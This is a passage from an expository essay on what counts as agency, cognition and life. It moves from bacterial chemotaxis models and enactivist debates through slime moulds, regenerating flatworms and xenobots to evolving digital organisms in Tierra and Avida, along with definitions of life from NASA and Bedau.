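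Other findings weaken this conclusion. In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, chemicals that resemble food but have no food value do not attract the cells, and when researchers block the metabolism of one attractant, the cells stop swimming towards it but still swim towards others. Igor Zhulin and colleagues found that even *E. coli* swims towards glycerol, which Adler had listed among the foods that do not attract it. *E. coli* can also perform some chemotaxis without most of its usual signalling pathway. Fumarate may explain this. It is an ordinary product of metabolism that acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, but as of 2010 nobody had tested whether it guides the cells to food.

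Egbert and colleagues asked how much a cell could do if its metabolism controlled its swimming directly. In their simulation a single reaction stands for the whole metabolism:

energy source + building material → catalyst + waste

The catalyst speeds up the reaction that produces it, but it also decays, so a cell without supplies gradually loses it. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more often it tumbles. The cell has no receptors and does not compare the present with the past. When it is well fed, it tumbles so often that it stays more or less where it is. When it is starving, it wanders at random until its metabolism picks up.

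The researchers spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square 200 units wide, and the cells gathered where food was most plentiful. When a second kind of food was available everywhere, they no longer gathered at the first, because they were already well fed. In another run, the cells had gathered around two different foods when the researchers added an inhibitor that made one of them useless. The cells left that food but stayed with the other. A substance that poisoned their metabolism repelled them, although they had no sensor for it.

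Two further runs were less predictable. In one, a source of energy on the right of the square was useless without a material found only in a strip on the left. Cells that wandered through the strip absorbed the material, and from then on the energy source attracted them. This resembles learning, since experience has changed an individual cell's later behaviour, but the change depends on a stock of material inside the cell. In the last run, energy and material increased in different directions, and the square also contained a patch of poison. The cells gathered where the combination of all three let the metabolism run well, which was neither where energy was highest nor where material was.

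The model is presented only as a proof that such a mechanism could work. The reaction rates were chosen by hand, partly to produce the behaviour being studied. Swimming uses none of the cells' resources, and the cells never use up the food around them. But the result weakens the case for requiring specialised receptors, as Khachouf and colleagues do, because these cells favour what sustains them and avoid what harms them without such receptors.

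Relying only on the metabolism has drawbacks too. With his model of *A* and *F*, Egbert compared four rules by which a cell might raise or lower its food supply:

- It keeps the food around it near a target level and ignores its metabolism.
- It keeps the chemicals of its metabolism near a target level and ignores the food outside.
- It looks for more food when its metabolism is declining and for less when it is growing.
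- It switches between the first rule and the third.

To make the comparison fair, he searched for good settings for every rule. The three simple rules all failed in some situations that a cell could have survived. A cell that responds only to the food outside behaves the same whether it is starving or about to burst, and a cell that responds only to its metabolism may keep seeking food when it already has more than enough around it. The cell that switched survived more situations than the others. This suggests why *E. coli* might have both kinds of control, though the model is too abstract to confirm this.

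Because of this mixture, adaptivity as Di Paolo defines it may be a matter of degree, even in the textbook example. His definition fits better the more the metabolism influences the flagella.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a test for agents. They argue that the usual definitions take too much for granted. For example, a well-known AI textbook defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which leaves perceiving and acting undefined. Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for being an agent.

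Individuality means the system itself marks off what belongs to it. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. A cell separates itself from its surroundings by making its membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues say robots usually count as agents in a weaker sense, because their parts hold together mechanically and their behaviour meets standards that a designer or observer finds useful.

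The second condition, interactional asymmetry, means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. It is surprisingly hard to say what that involves. One might look for whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Or one might look for whichever side has the greater statistical influence, but apart from a split second at the start, a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way. The solution that Barandiaran and colleagues propose is to ask who changes the terms of the interaction:

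d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the agent and *E* is the state of the environment. In the first two equations, the agent and environment affect each other symmetrically. The letter *p* stands for conditions that govern the interaction, such as whether the diver's feet are on solid ground. The third equation means that the agent's state changes these conditions at certain times. For example, the diver's muscles take her from standing to free fall, and then gravity takes over. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that it can be unclear whether something is a condition or just another variable.

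Normativity, the third condition, means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A bacterium's search for food can fail in this sense because the bacterium will die without food, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow its orbit.

Barandiaran and colleagues work through five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
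| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts apply to particular interactions, so the kitten is an agent when it crawls towards its mother but not when it is being warmed.

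They then describe a kind of network of processes that would satisfy all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so any of them would run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions in its environment, and it changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Living things that have to regulate their interactions meet this description, so life of that kind is sufficient for agency. It is not necessary, because the processes need not be chemical. They could be patterns of activity in a brain, or habits that sustain one another, and the definition doesn't rule out a machine with processes of the right kind.

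The bacterium in the table has a metabolism that affects its swimming, which matters to whether it counts as an agent. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed rule, regardless of the state of the rest, acts as an external constraint on the agent. The signalling pathway that Adler's experiments seemed to reveal is close to such a subsystem, so on this classic account *E. coli* may not count as an agent by the footnote's standard. It does count under the main definition, which requires only that the change helps to maintain the system, because following the receptors usually does.

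The test is of little use as a guide to danger. Harmless strains of *E. coli* and strains that cause serious illness can swim towards food in the same way, so the definition does not distinguish between them. The definition also excludes Ashby's anti-aircraft gun, as does a strict reading of Ashby's own definition.

### Circles, arrows and candle flames

Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward (2015) object to the step from self-production to purpose. In *Living Systems*, they contrast enactivists such as Thompson with Maturana, who also equated life with cognition but thought that living things, like everything else in nature, have no purposes.

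Thompson distinguishes a cell, which determines its own behaviour, from a cash machine, which people control from outside. Maturana answers that the structure of any physical system determines how it changes. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers a change, but the recorder's structure determines what that change is. In this sense the tape recorder determines its own behaviour as much as the cell does.

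Enactivists also appeal to the circular organisation of living things. What a bacterium senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. Villalobos and Ward accept this description but deny that it supports the conclusion. They argue that sensing and moving form a loop through the environment and that a loop, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction, so nothing in it makes one part the goal of the rest. The idea that the bacterium is heading for something in the environment comes from an observer who is watching from there.

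A bacterium responds to sugar and ignores many other chemicals, but that doesn't settle the matter either. A candle flame needs oxygen and makes no use of nitrogen, but nobody thinks oxygen is valuable to the flame. Perhaps circular organisation and selective response together amount to a purpose when neither does alone. Villalobos and Ward reply that enactivists need to explain why the combination would amount to a purpose.

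The objection is a good one against anyone who derives purposes from self-production alone. But Di Paolo had already argued that self-production is not enough, and Villalobos and Ward explicitly set aside his notion of adaptivity, which excludes the flame. Hot gas rising from a candle draws in fresh air, but this draught weakens as the flame does, and nothing in the flame counteracts its decline.

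A star is a harder case. When fusion slows in the core of a star like the sun, the core contracts and heats up, which speeds up fusion again and reverses a trend that would otherwise put the star out. A defender of Di Paolo can reply that the star does not distinguish one tendency from another, since the same balance of pressure and gravity operates all the time. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer more clearly that the star is not a network in which every process needs the others, because gravity would continue without fusion.

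Even so, a critic in Maturana's tradition could accept every fact about the bacterium's regulation and deny that any of it is purposeful. A starving cell obeys the laws of chemistry as exactly as a thriving one, so its death is not obviously a failure rather than just something that happens. Enactivists answer that a cell, unlike a planet, exists only as long as it keeps doing certain things, and that this gives it a standard which no observer has to supply. Ward later used a modest version of this idea in *An enactive account of placebo effects* (Ongaro and Ward, 2017), which attributes a "minimal normativity" to living organisms but does not claim to offer arguments that would compel anyone to accept the enactivist framework.

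We can leave much of this dispute open and still sort systems. People who disagree about purposes can still agree on whether a system regulates itself relative to limits that its own activity creates, because that is a question about how the system works.

### Whether life is enough for cognition

Many cognitive scientists would say that the bacterium lacks something more basic, because a cell that merely reacts to chemicals has no representations. These are internal states that stand for things and can be wrong about them, and on a traditional view cognition operates on them.

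The tags on the receptors of *E. coli* are a possible candidate for a representation. Their number depends on the recent concentration of an attractant, and the cell's behaviour depends on how that record compares with the present concentration. The system can go wrong, in a sense, when it leads the cell to a chemical it cannot use. But one can explain the whole sequence from binding to tumbling in chemical terms, without saying that anything stands for anything else. If this counts against representation in the bacterium, supporters of representation in animals have to explain why a complete account of an animal's neurons would not count against it there too.

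Enactivists prefer to question whether cognition needs representations at all. Khachouf and colleagues cite work by Walter Freeman and Christine Skarda on the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells. The bulb's response to an odour depended more on the animal's situation and behaviour than on the odour's physical features. This is evidence against a fixed code with one pattern for each smell. It is weaker evidence against representations in general, since a representation may vary with context, and it is not evidence that a bacterium has cognition.

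Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken argued in 2006 for a position between these two. They accept that bacteria can have a minimal form of cognition but deny that metabolism is enough for it. They count *E. coli*'s swimming as cognition because it coordinates sensing with movement and so changes the bacterium's relation to its surroundings. They don't count its switch to making lactose-digesting enzymes when glucose runs out, because that adjusts only its internal chemistry. This agrees with Bourgine and Stewart's verdict on the simulated membrane, and it implies that an organism that regulates its chemistry but never coordinates sensing with movement is alive but not cognitive.

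They include *E. coli* because it has a signalling pathway from receptors to flagella, which they compare to a nervous system. If this pathway really works independently of the metabolism, it would count as an external constraint under Barandiaran and colleagues' footnote. A bacterium steered entirely by its receptors would therefore be a clear case of minimal cognition but a doubtful case of agency. One of Egbert's simulated cells, steered only by its metabolism, would come closer to agency but would lack the signalling pathway that qualifies *E. coli* as cognitive.

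## Slime moulds, flatworms and robots made of living cells

The dispute about the bacterium is mostly over whether it has any cognition. Researchers in the field of basal cognition instead treat intelligence as a matter of degree and study how well organisms and tissues solve problems without a brain. The best known of them is Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, who wants a single scale for cells, animals and machines.

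### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends part of its life as one giant cell with millions of nuclei and no nerves. It spreads over surfaces as a network of tubes, which contract rhythmically and pump fluid back and forth. For *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues put pieces of it into a maze a few centimetres across. The pieces spread and merged into a single cell that filled every corridor. The researchers then placed food at two points. Over several hours the cell withdrew from dead ends and longer routes, until one thick tube connected the two points by the shortest route.

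That route involved two choices. The cell favoured the shorter path when the alternatives were about 33 and 41 millimetres long, but the other two, at about 44 and 45 millimetres, were too close in length for it to show a clear preference. Nakagaki and colleagues interpreted this as primitive intelligence. But the cell was already in every corridor when the food arrived, so it only had to give up the useless parts of its body, whereas a mouse in a maze has to find the way.

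Mayne (2017), in *When the path is never shortest*, set *Physarum* a harder task. He cut agar jelly to the plan of a two-bedroom flat, put an oat flake in each room and lit the walls and hallways from below, because the slime mould avoids light. It started in the entrance hall, and he photographed it every four hours for two days. In all three runs it eventually linked the flakes in a ring, but by a different route each time. One route was as short as possible. Another doubled back early on and was 2,060 millimetres long, about 15% longer than the computed minimum of 1,795.

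Mayne concludes that the slime mould did not solve shortest-path problems reliably under these conditions, but he did only three runs and could not fully control moisture, microbes or the health of the cells. More important for a theory of goals, he also observes that the slime mould never stops at an answer, so an observer has to decide when it has finished. Finding the shortest route is a goal set by the experimenter, and the branches that Mayne counted as redundant might help a cell whose tubes sometimes break.

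A detour is a better test, because the organism has to move away from the food to reach it. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues put a U-shaped barrier between *Physarum* and some sugar, so that the direct route led into a dead end. *Physarum* leaves slime behind as it crawls and tends to avoid places already coated in it. On clean agar, 96% of the cells got round the barrier. When the researchers first coated the agar with slime, which made the trail useless as a record, only 33% did. The cell was using its trail as a memory outside its body, so the system that solved the problem was arguably the cell together with its trail.

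### Remembering cold spells

In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa, Nakagaki and colleagues tested whether *Physarum* could anticipate an event. They let it crawl along a narrow lane in air at 26 degrees and 90% humidity. Three times, an hour apart, they made the air colder and drier for ten minutes, and each time the cells slowed down. After that the air stayed warm and damp, but many of the cells, though far from all, still slowed down at about the time a fourth cold spell would have come. Later, when the cells had returned to steady crawling, a single cold spell was enough to bring back the hourly slowing.

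This counts as learning, the second sense of adapting, if a change that lasts for hours is long enough. Saigusa and colleagues proposed that the cell contains many chemical oscillators with different periods. Regular cold spells synchronise some of them, and these stay in step for a while after the cold spells stop. That would explain the anticipation without an internal representation of the future.

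### Flatworms that grow a second head

Planarian flatworms have small brains, but a piece cut from the middle of the body has none and still grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. Levin's explanation involves the voltage that all cells maintain across their membranes and the electrical signals that neighbouring cells share through channels called gap junctions. His group has long studied how closing those channels with a drug affects regeneration.

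In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut pieces from worms and briefly exposed them to octanol, which has this effect. About a quarter regrew with a head at each end. The rest looked normal, but when the researchers cut them again weeks later in plain water, about a quarter of them also grew two heads. The two-headed worms kept growing back with two heads when cut again. The drug was gone by then and had not edited the worms' genes, so it must have caused some other lasting change in the tissue. Levin describes this change as a memory of the body plan.

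This is weaker evidence of adaptivity than it seems, because a second head does the worm no obvious good. The experiment shows that experience can have a lasting effect, which is a form of memory, but it doesn't show improvement. A 2019 study from Levin's laboratory is better evidence. Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept flatworms in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks the potassium channels that cells need for their normal voltage. The worms' heads disintegrated within days, but while still in the solution the worms grew new heads that tolerated barium. Flatworms are unlikely to have encountered so much barium during their evolution, so they probably had no ready-made response to it. It is still unclear how their cells found one that worked.

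### Frog and human cells on their own

Levin's group has also taken cells out of the body. In 2020 Sam Kriegman and colleagues used a computer to evolve designs for small clumps of passive and contracting tissue, then built some of them by hand from the skin and heart muscle of frog embryos. These "xenobots" were less than a millimetre across and crawled along the bottom of a dish. The following year the group used only embryonic skin cells, without computer-generated designs. The cells rounded up into a ball, grew cilia (tiny beating hairs) and swam. When the researchers cut a xenobot open, it closed the wound and became round again.

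Xenobots can also reproduce by pushing loose stem cells into piles as they swim. Piles that are large enough become new xenobots. Nothing suggests that the new xenobots inherit the individual traits of the old ones, so this copying isn't evolution in the third sense.

Anthrobots, which Gizem Gumuskaya and colleagues described in 2023, grow from cells taken from the airways of adult humans. A single cell multiplies into a ball 30 to 500 micrometres wide, with cilia on the outside, and the ball may live for several weeks. When the researchers laid a cluster of anthrobots across a scratch in a layer of human neurons, the neurons beneath the cluster grew back across the gap within about three days.

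Two 2025 studies from the group found that hundreds of genes were more active in xenobots than in frog embryos of the same age, and that thousands were active at different levels in anthrobots than in the cells they came from. A genome can evidently support a body that evolution never selected for. These studies don't establish whether the constructs solve problems. Nobody has shown that mending neurons is a goal of the anthrobots rather than a side effect of where the researchers put them. The xenobot that closes its wound is a better candidate for problem solving, because it returns to a particular state after a disturbance.

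### Goals and how large they are

Levin uses "goal" for a state that a system returns to by different routes when something disturbs it. In one of his examples, a 2012 experiment, his group scrambled the faces of tadpoles so that the eyes and jaws started in the wrong places. Many of the faces became largely normal as the tadpoles grew, although the organs had to move along unusual paths. If each organ had moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the faces would have stayed scrambled.

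Levin compares very different systems by how large a goal each can pursue in space and time, a range he calls the system's cognitive light cone. A bacterium's covers the sugar around it and a few seconds of the past. A dog can care about things that happen nearby over hours or days, but not about what will happen in the next town in two months. A person may work for something that will happen on another continent after her death. Cells that join up can have larger goals than any one of them has alone, as when a flatworm's tissue rebuilds a head. Levin describes cancer as the reverse, in which cells lose electrical contact with the rest and return to the goals of a single cell.

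The size of a system's goal is separate from its skill at reaching it. A chess program is extremely skilled at a goal that fits on 64 squares. A guided missile corrects its course towards a target thousands of kilometres away, so its goal covers far more space than a flatworm's. The size of a goal can't show whose goal it is, though it seems natural to say that this one belongs to the people who launched the missile.

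For skill there is a newer measure. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (2025), Robert Chis-Ciure and Levin compare the cost of finding a solution by a random walk with the cost to the organism:

*K* = log₁₀(random cost / organism's cost)

A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means a tenfold increase in efficiency. By their estimate, an amoeba following a chemical trail is about 200 times as efficient as chance, which gives a score of about 2.3, and the flatworms in barium are about 10²¹ times as efficient as chance, which gives a score of about 21.

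The second figure depends strongly on what counts as chance. Ashby's thousand variables would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds to become stable if they all had to do so at once, but only 2,000 seconds if they did so one after another. Compared with the all-at-once search, the step-by-step search would score about 298, although it is just as blind. The flatworm's score may therefore reflect how biology divides its problems into parts more than how cleverly it searches. That would still be useful to know, but readers might not realise it from a score labelled intelligence.

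### Chemistry without goals

Critics of basal cognition think that chemistry explains these results and that goals add nothing to the explanation. They can appeal to Morgan's canon, a rule of animal psychology against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes if lower ones are enough. *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2022) quotes the canon from a study of slime moulds.

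For the maze, lower ones seem to do. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), a follow-up to the maze experiment, suggests that interacting rhythms within the cell may be enough to describe the result. A later mathematical model is simpler still. Suppose that two tubes, of lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂, connect the same two pieces of food. The pressure difference *P* between their ends is then the same for both. *D* measures how easily fluid passes through a tube, and *Q* is the flow:

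*Q*₁ = *D*₁*P*/*L*₁ and *Q*₂ = *D*₂*P*/*L*₂

Flow widens a tube, and without flow the tube shrinks. With the constants set to one,

d*D*₁/d*t* = *Q*₁ − *D*₁ and d*D*₂/d*t* = *Q*₂ − *D*₂

Both tubes shrink at the same proportional rate, but the same pressure drives more fluid through the shorter one. The ratio *D*₁/*D*₂ therefore grows at the proportional rate *P*(1/*L*₁ − 1/*L*₂), which is positive when the first tube is shorter. Eventually the longer tube almost disappears. The equations contain no term for a goal, and no part of the cell has to compare the two routes.

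Even a mixture of chemicals can do something similar. Nakagaki and Yamada, in *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, remark that the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a non-living mixture in which waves spread outwards, may also navigate a maze. Ágota Tóth, a co-author of the maze paper, had already helped to find shortest paths with such waves in 1995. In that work, the researchers had to work out the path from pictures of the moving waves, whereas the slime mould leaves a tube along the path. This is a real difference, but it hardly means that the slime mould has a goal and the mixture lacks one.

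Levin replies that a system can have a chemical explanation and still have goals, just as a thermostat has both a wiring diagram and a set temperature. He treats the question as a practical one, asking whether viewing a system as goal-directed helps people predict and control it. The right tools depend on the system. People have to rebuild a clock's works to change what it does, but they can adjust a thermostat by turning the dial, train a dog, and sometimes persuade a person with reasons. On this view the flatworm is more like the thermostat than the clock, because a short treatment changed what its tissue builds and nobody had to guide each cell in building the second head.

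This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that talk of goals must be unscientific. How useful such talk is in a given case depends on whether it leads to predictions or experiments that chemistry alone would not have suggested. Biologists could have closed gap junctions out of curiosity, and the idea of a target body plan did not predict that a quarter of the worms would grow two heads. But the idea did give them a reason to cut the normal-looking worms again, which was the more surprising half of the experiment. So talk of goals is probably useful for flatworms. It adds little for the maze, because two short equations already predict which tube survives.

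The scale still excludes almost nothing. Levin accepts that even a thermostat belongs on it, near the bottom. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* draws a similar conclusion from a deliberately modest definition, by which a system with a single function has some intelligence if it performs that function flexibly and adaptively. Gershenson's account of cognition, which included rocks, was just as broad. Levin can answer that temperature scales are useful even though they exclude nothing, but the comparison is less convincing because he has no equivalent of a thermometer. An observer must decide what a system's goal is before measuring its size, and observers may well disagree about anything less familiar than a dog.

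### Intelligence with and without life

Other researchers in this tradition reserve cognition for living things. Pamela Lyon, quoted in *Cognition and Intelligence* (2025), defines cognition as all the means by which an organism gets to know features of its surroundings, values them and deals with them so as to meet its basic needs, above all to survive, grow and reproduce. Her definition covers regulation and learning. It includes bacteria and slime moulds but excludes thermostats and chess programs, which have no such needs. Xenobots are hard to classify because they survive for a while on what their cells have stored but never eat or mature.

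The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *Cognition and Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, distinguishes cognition from intelligence more sharply. She defines cognition as the life process itself, a living system's continuing self-production (autopoiesis) and sense-making. It comes in degrees, from a cell's sensing and regulation to far more complex organisation. Intelligence is how competently that organisation solves problems in pursuit of goals when conditions are new, disturbed or uncertain. A slime mould is therefore always cognitive, even when crawling about a familiar dish, and its intelligence shows in how well it gets past a new barrier.

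In her view, present AI systems have "engineered or derivative intelligence". They may carry out functions that resemble cognition, but they are not cognitive in the biological sense. Their intelligence is real in that they can solve problems, but derivative because people supply the goals, training material and standards of success, whereas a cell's standard comes from its need to keep itself going.

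This division is somewhat strained. If intelligence is the competence of a living organisation, then machines cannot have it by definition, and the word "derivative" stretches the concept to cover them. But the division also allows for systems that have nothing at stake yet are very good at reaching goals, which a definition by life alone would miss.

The definition does not provide a test for deciding what a new machine is. Dodig-Crnkovic's *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) does claim testable consequences for her wider framework. If cognition depends on how the parts of a whole living system work together, then cutting the links between cells should damage regulation even where each cell's own signalling still works. She cites the flatworm experiments in support. But a biologist who never uses the word cognition would expect the same damage, so the prediction cannot show that her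 definition is better, and she leaves testing the unified model to future research. She also has to exclude "smart" materials such as shape-memory alloys, which store traces of what has happened to them. She calls their behaviour proto-cognition rather than cognition because they don't maintain themselves. That distinction is clear enough for a piece of metal, but less so for the oil droplets that Martin Hanczyc and Takashi Ikegami made move through water using a chemical reaction inside them. Hanczyc and Ikegami saw signs of feedback that might support self-regulation, and perhaps even self-production.

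For judging danger, a system's degree of intelligence is more useful than whether it has cognition. A system that gets round obstacles towards a distant goal can do more harm than one that stops at the first barrier, whether or not it is alive and whoever chose the goal. Ashby's anti-aircraft gun at least appears on Levin's scale, at a position that depends on how far it can reach and how well it corrects its errors. Both affect how much danger the pilot is in.

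## Computer programs and language models that reproduce and evolve

Xenobots can reproduce but, as far as anyone knows, do not evolve. Some computer programs do both. They copy themselves with occasional mistakes, compete for memory and processor time, and change a great deal over thousands of generations. They have no cell membrane and make no chemicals, so several families of definitions of life exclude them. The Darwinian family may include them, because it defines life by evolution, the third sense of adapting.

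### What the NASA definition requires

The best-known Darwinian definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". A panel of 12 scientists who advised NASA discussed it in about 1992. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist on the panel, referred to it in a book foreword two years later, and people have often credited him with it since. Joyce explained to Mullen (2013) in *Forming a Definition for Life* that nobody voted on the wording, and that NASA neither endorses it nor uses it to decide what to fund.

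Darwinian evolution requires that the members of a population reproduce, that they differ in ways their offspring inherit, and that some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. A population with no inherited differences stays the same from one generation to the next. If the differences exist but don't affect reproduction, new traits spread only by chance.

Joyce takes "capable of Darwinian evolution" to describe a population or a whole ecology, so a sterile mule is no more of a problem for the definition than a fertile horse. His reading is nearly the opposite of the usual worry, which is that the definition counts viruses as alive and excludes mules.

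"Self-sustaining" refers to information, since every living thing needs energy and materials from outside. The system must contain all the information it needs to evolve. A virus alone fails this test because it needs its host's machinery to evolve, but the virus and host cell together pass. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can evolve in a test tube if researchers add enzymes that copy it. But those enzymes evolved in organisms and cannot evolve in the tube. Joyce calls the enzymes "information for free" and does not count the RNA as alive.

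The word "chemical" was a practical choice. The panel discussed whether life could exist purely as information, but NASA did not expect to find computers on Mars. Applying the definition to programs requires dropping "chemical", which does not seem to go against any principle behind the definition.

"Capable" is the vaguest term. Joyce's laboratory has made a system of RNA molecules that contains all the information for its own evolution, but he hesitated to call it alive because it had not evolved any new functions. He could not say how capable a system has to be. The definition is popular among astrobiologists, although Cowing (2026) reports in *The Origin, Extension, and Future of the "NASA Definition" of Life* that it is "imprecise and difficult to implement".

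### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the first worlds of evolving programs, "to synthesize rather than simulate life". In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he counts a system as living if it reproduces itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, which should produce structures that its designer never planned.

Tierra is a virtual computer, a program that imitates a computer with its own simple machine language. Ray chose this design partly for safety, because programs that evolved in the language of real computers might turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate. Programs in Tierra's language cannot run anywhere else. The language, which has only 32 instructions, also tolerates random changes better than ordinary machine code, where nearly any such change stops the program working.

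Ray wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could do nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, and subtracts their positions to get its own length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It separates from the copy, which gets a virtual processor of its own, and starts on the next one.

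Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. When it is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, usually the older ones first, though errors move a program up the queue. About one random change occurs for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Tierra does not score the programs, and those that copy themselves quickly and avoid deletion for longer leave more descendants. In most evolutionary simulations, by contrast, the simulator does the copying and selects by a standard the designer wrote. Planners often improve bus timetables this way, but as Hintze remarks, a timetable is not alive, because it cannot copy itself.

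Parasites usually appeared within a few million executed instructions. One changed bit can turn a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The program then calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, which leaves out the copying routine. The short offspring can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run, though not overwrite, one another's code, so the offspring can use a neighbour's copying routine.

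In the arms race that followed, some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and some parasites of 51 instructions overcame that resistance. Hyper-parasites then appeared, which captured a parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite instead. After they had driven the parasites to extinction, they were replaced by programs of 61 instructions, which could reproduce only when they lay next to others of their kind and passed control from one to the next. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions settled between these programs and intercepted control as it passed. Ray had designed none of this into the ancestor. In a longer run, one lineage also evolved loop unrolling, a technique human programmers use to save time, here by doing several steps of copying on each pass.

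Ray's runs are strong evidence that programs can evolve, since anyone can read the genomes line by line. It is less clear whether the evolution is open-ended. In his longest runs, the populations shifted abruptly from programs of around 80 instructions to programs of 400 to 800. The dominant sizes kept changing after that, but he had not yet seen a population leave that range.

Critics often object that simulated life is no more alive than a simulated storm is wet. This is a good objection to Egbert's simulated bacteria, which are numbers that stand for a cell and its food, but the programs in Tierra don't stand for anything else. When one of them copies itself, the computer's memory then contains two copies of it, and a hyper-parasite uses processing time that another program would have had. So Tierra contains an instance of life if evolving is enough for life, but it is at most a model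 if life also requires a body that builds itself out of matter.

### How a complex function evolved in Avida

Avida is a similar system in which researchers can also reward programs for solving problems. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to study how evolution can produce a feature that needs many parts working together, a difficulty Darwin raised about the eye.

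Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. In each program, 15 instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. A program could get extra energy, which let it run faster, by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Avida's language has only one built-in logic operation, nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so a program has to build every other function out of nands. The reward multiplies a program's energy by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of nands that the function needs. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. It needs five nands, so performing it multiplies the program's energy by 2⁵ = 32.

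The researchers varied which functions earned a reward and counted how many populations evolved EQU:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and most simpler ones, with one or two left out | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more genomes, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million in the first row. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, so a blind search for a complete solution is hopeless. Ashby's calculation about his thousand variables explains the difference, since a search is far faster when it can keep its partial successes. Rewards for simpler functions preserved pieces of code that EQU could later use. No particular piece was essential, because EQU still evolved in some populations whichever one or two rewards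 were missing.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage through all 344 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111, in a program of 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. One harmful mutation, immediately before EQU appeared, disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost EQU too, which showed that the harmful change had been necessary in that lineage.

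The researchers decided that EQU was worth having, so a program that performs it meets a standard that people chose. But a lineage that stops copying itself disappears from Avida whatever the researchers prefer, so the need to copy is closer to a real viability limit than the homeostat's 45-degree mark. That limit applies to the lineage, though, and a single program does nothing to maintain itself that is comparable to a bacterium rebuilding its membrane.

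### Life as supple adaptation

The philosopher Mark Bedau thinks a definition of life should start with the population. In *Four puzzles about life*, he proposes that the primary form of life is supple adaptation, the continual production of new kinds of solutions to new kinds of problems. Something is living if it is a system that adapts in this way, or if such a system explains it in the right way. Evolving populations and ecosystems are therefore alive because they adapt, while organisms, organs and cells are alive because an evolving system created them and sustains them.

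A thermostat isn't supple, because it always gives the same kind of response to the same kind of change. Bedau also denies that it has goals of its own. Natural selection alone is not enough for suppleness, since it often reaches a point where it yields only minor variations on old solutions. It isn't necessary either, because learning, or the inheritance of acquired traits, might also keep producing new solutions. His idea therefore isn't limited to evolution in the third sense, although his main examples are evolving populations.

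The second clause covers sterile animals such as mules and neutered cats, which play no part in evolution but exist only because fertile animals do. A mature forest that has stopped changing is a harder case for the theory, because the trees are alive although their ecosystem no longer adapts. Bedau answers that such pauses are temporary, and he accepts that the theory is false if they are not. Joyce asks only whether a system is capable of evolving, whereas Bedau holds that a system that could adapt but never does is never alive.

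Bedau accepts the strange consequence that populations of viruses or clay crystals, and even economies, count as living if their adaptation is supple enough. He says he is trying to explain the phenomena of life, not to describe how people now use the word. This makes his theory hard to refute with odd examples, but it also means that we learn less about a system from a verdict of "alive" than people would normally expect. A bigger gap is that he doesn't fully explain the phrase "in the right way". He wants to exclude cars and spiders' webs, which living things also create, but leaves it to future scientists to explain how these differ from organs and cells.

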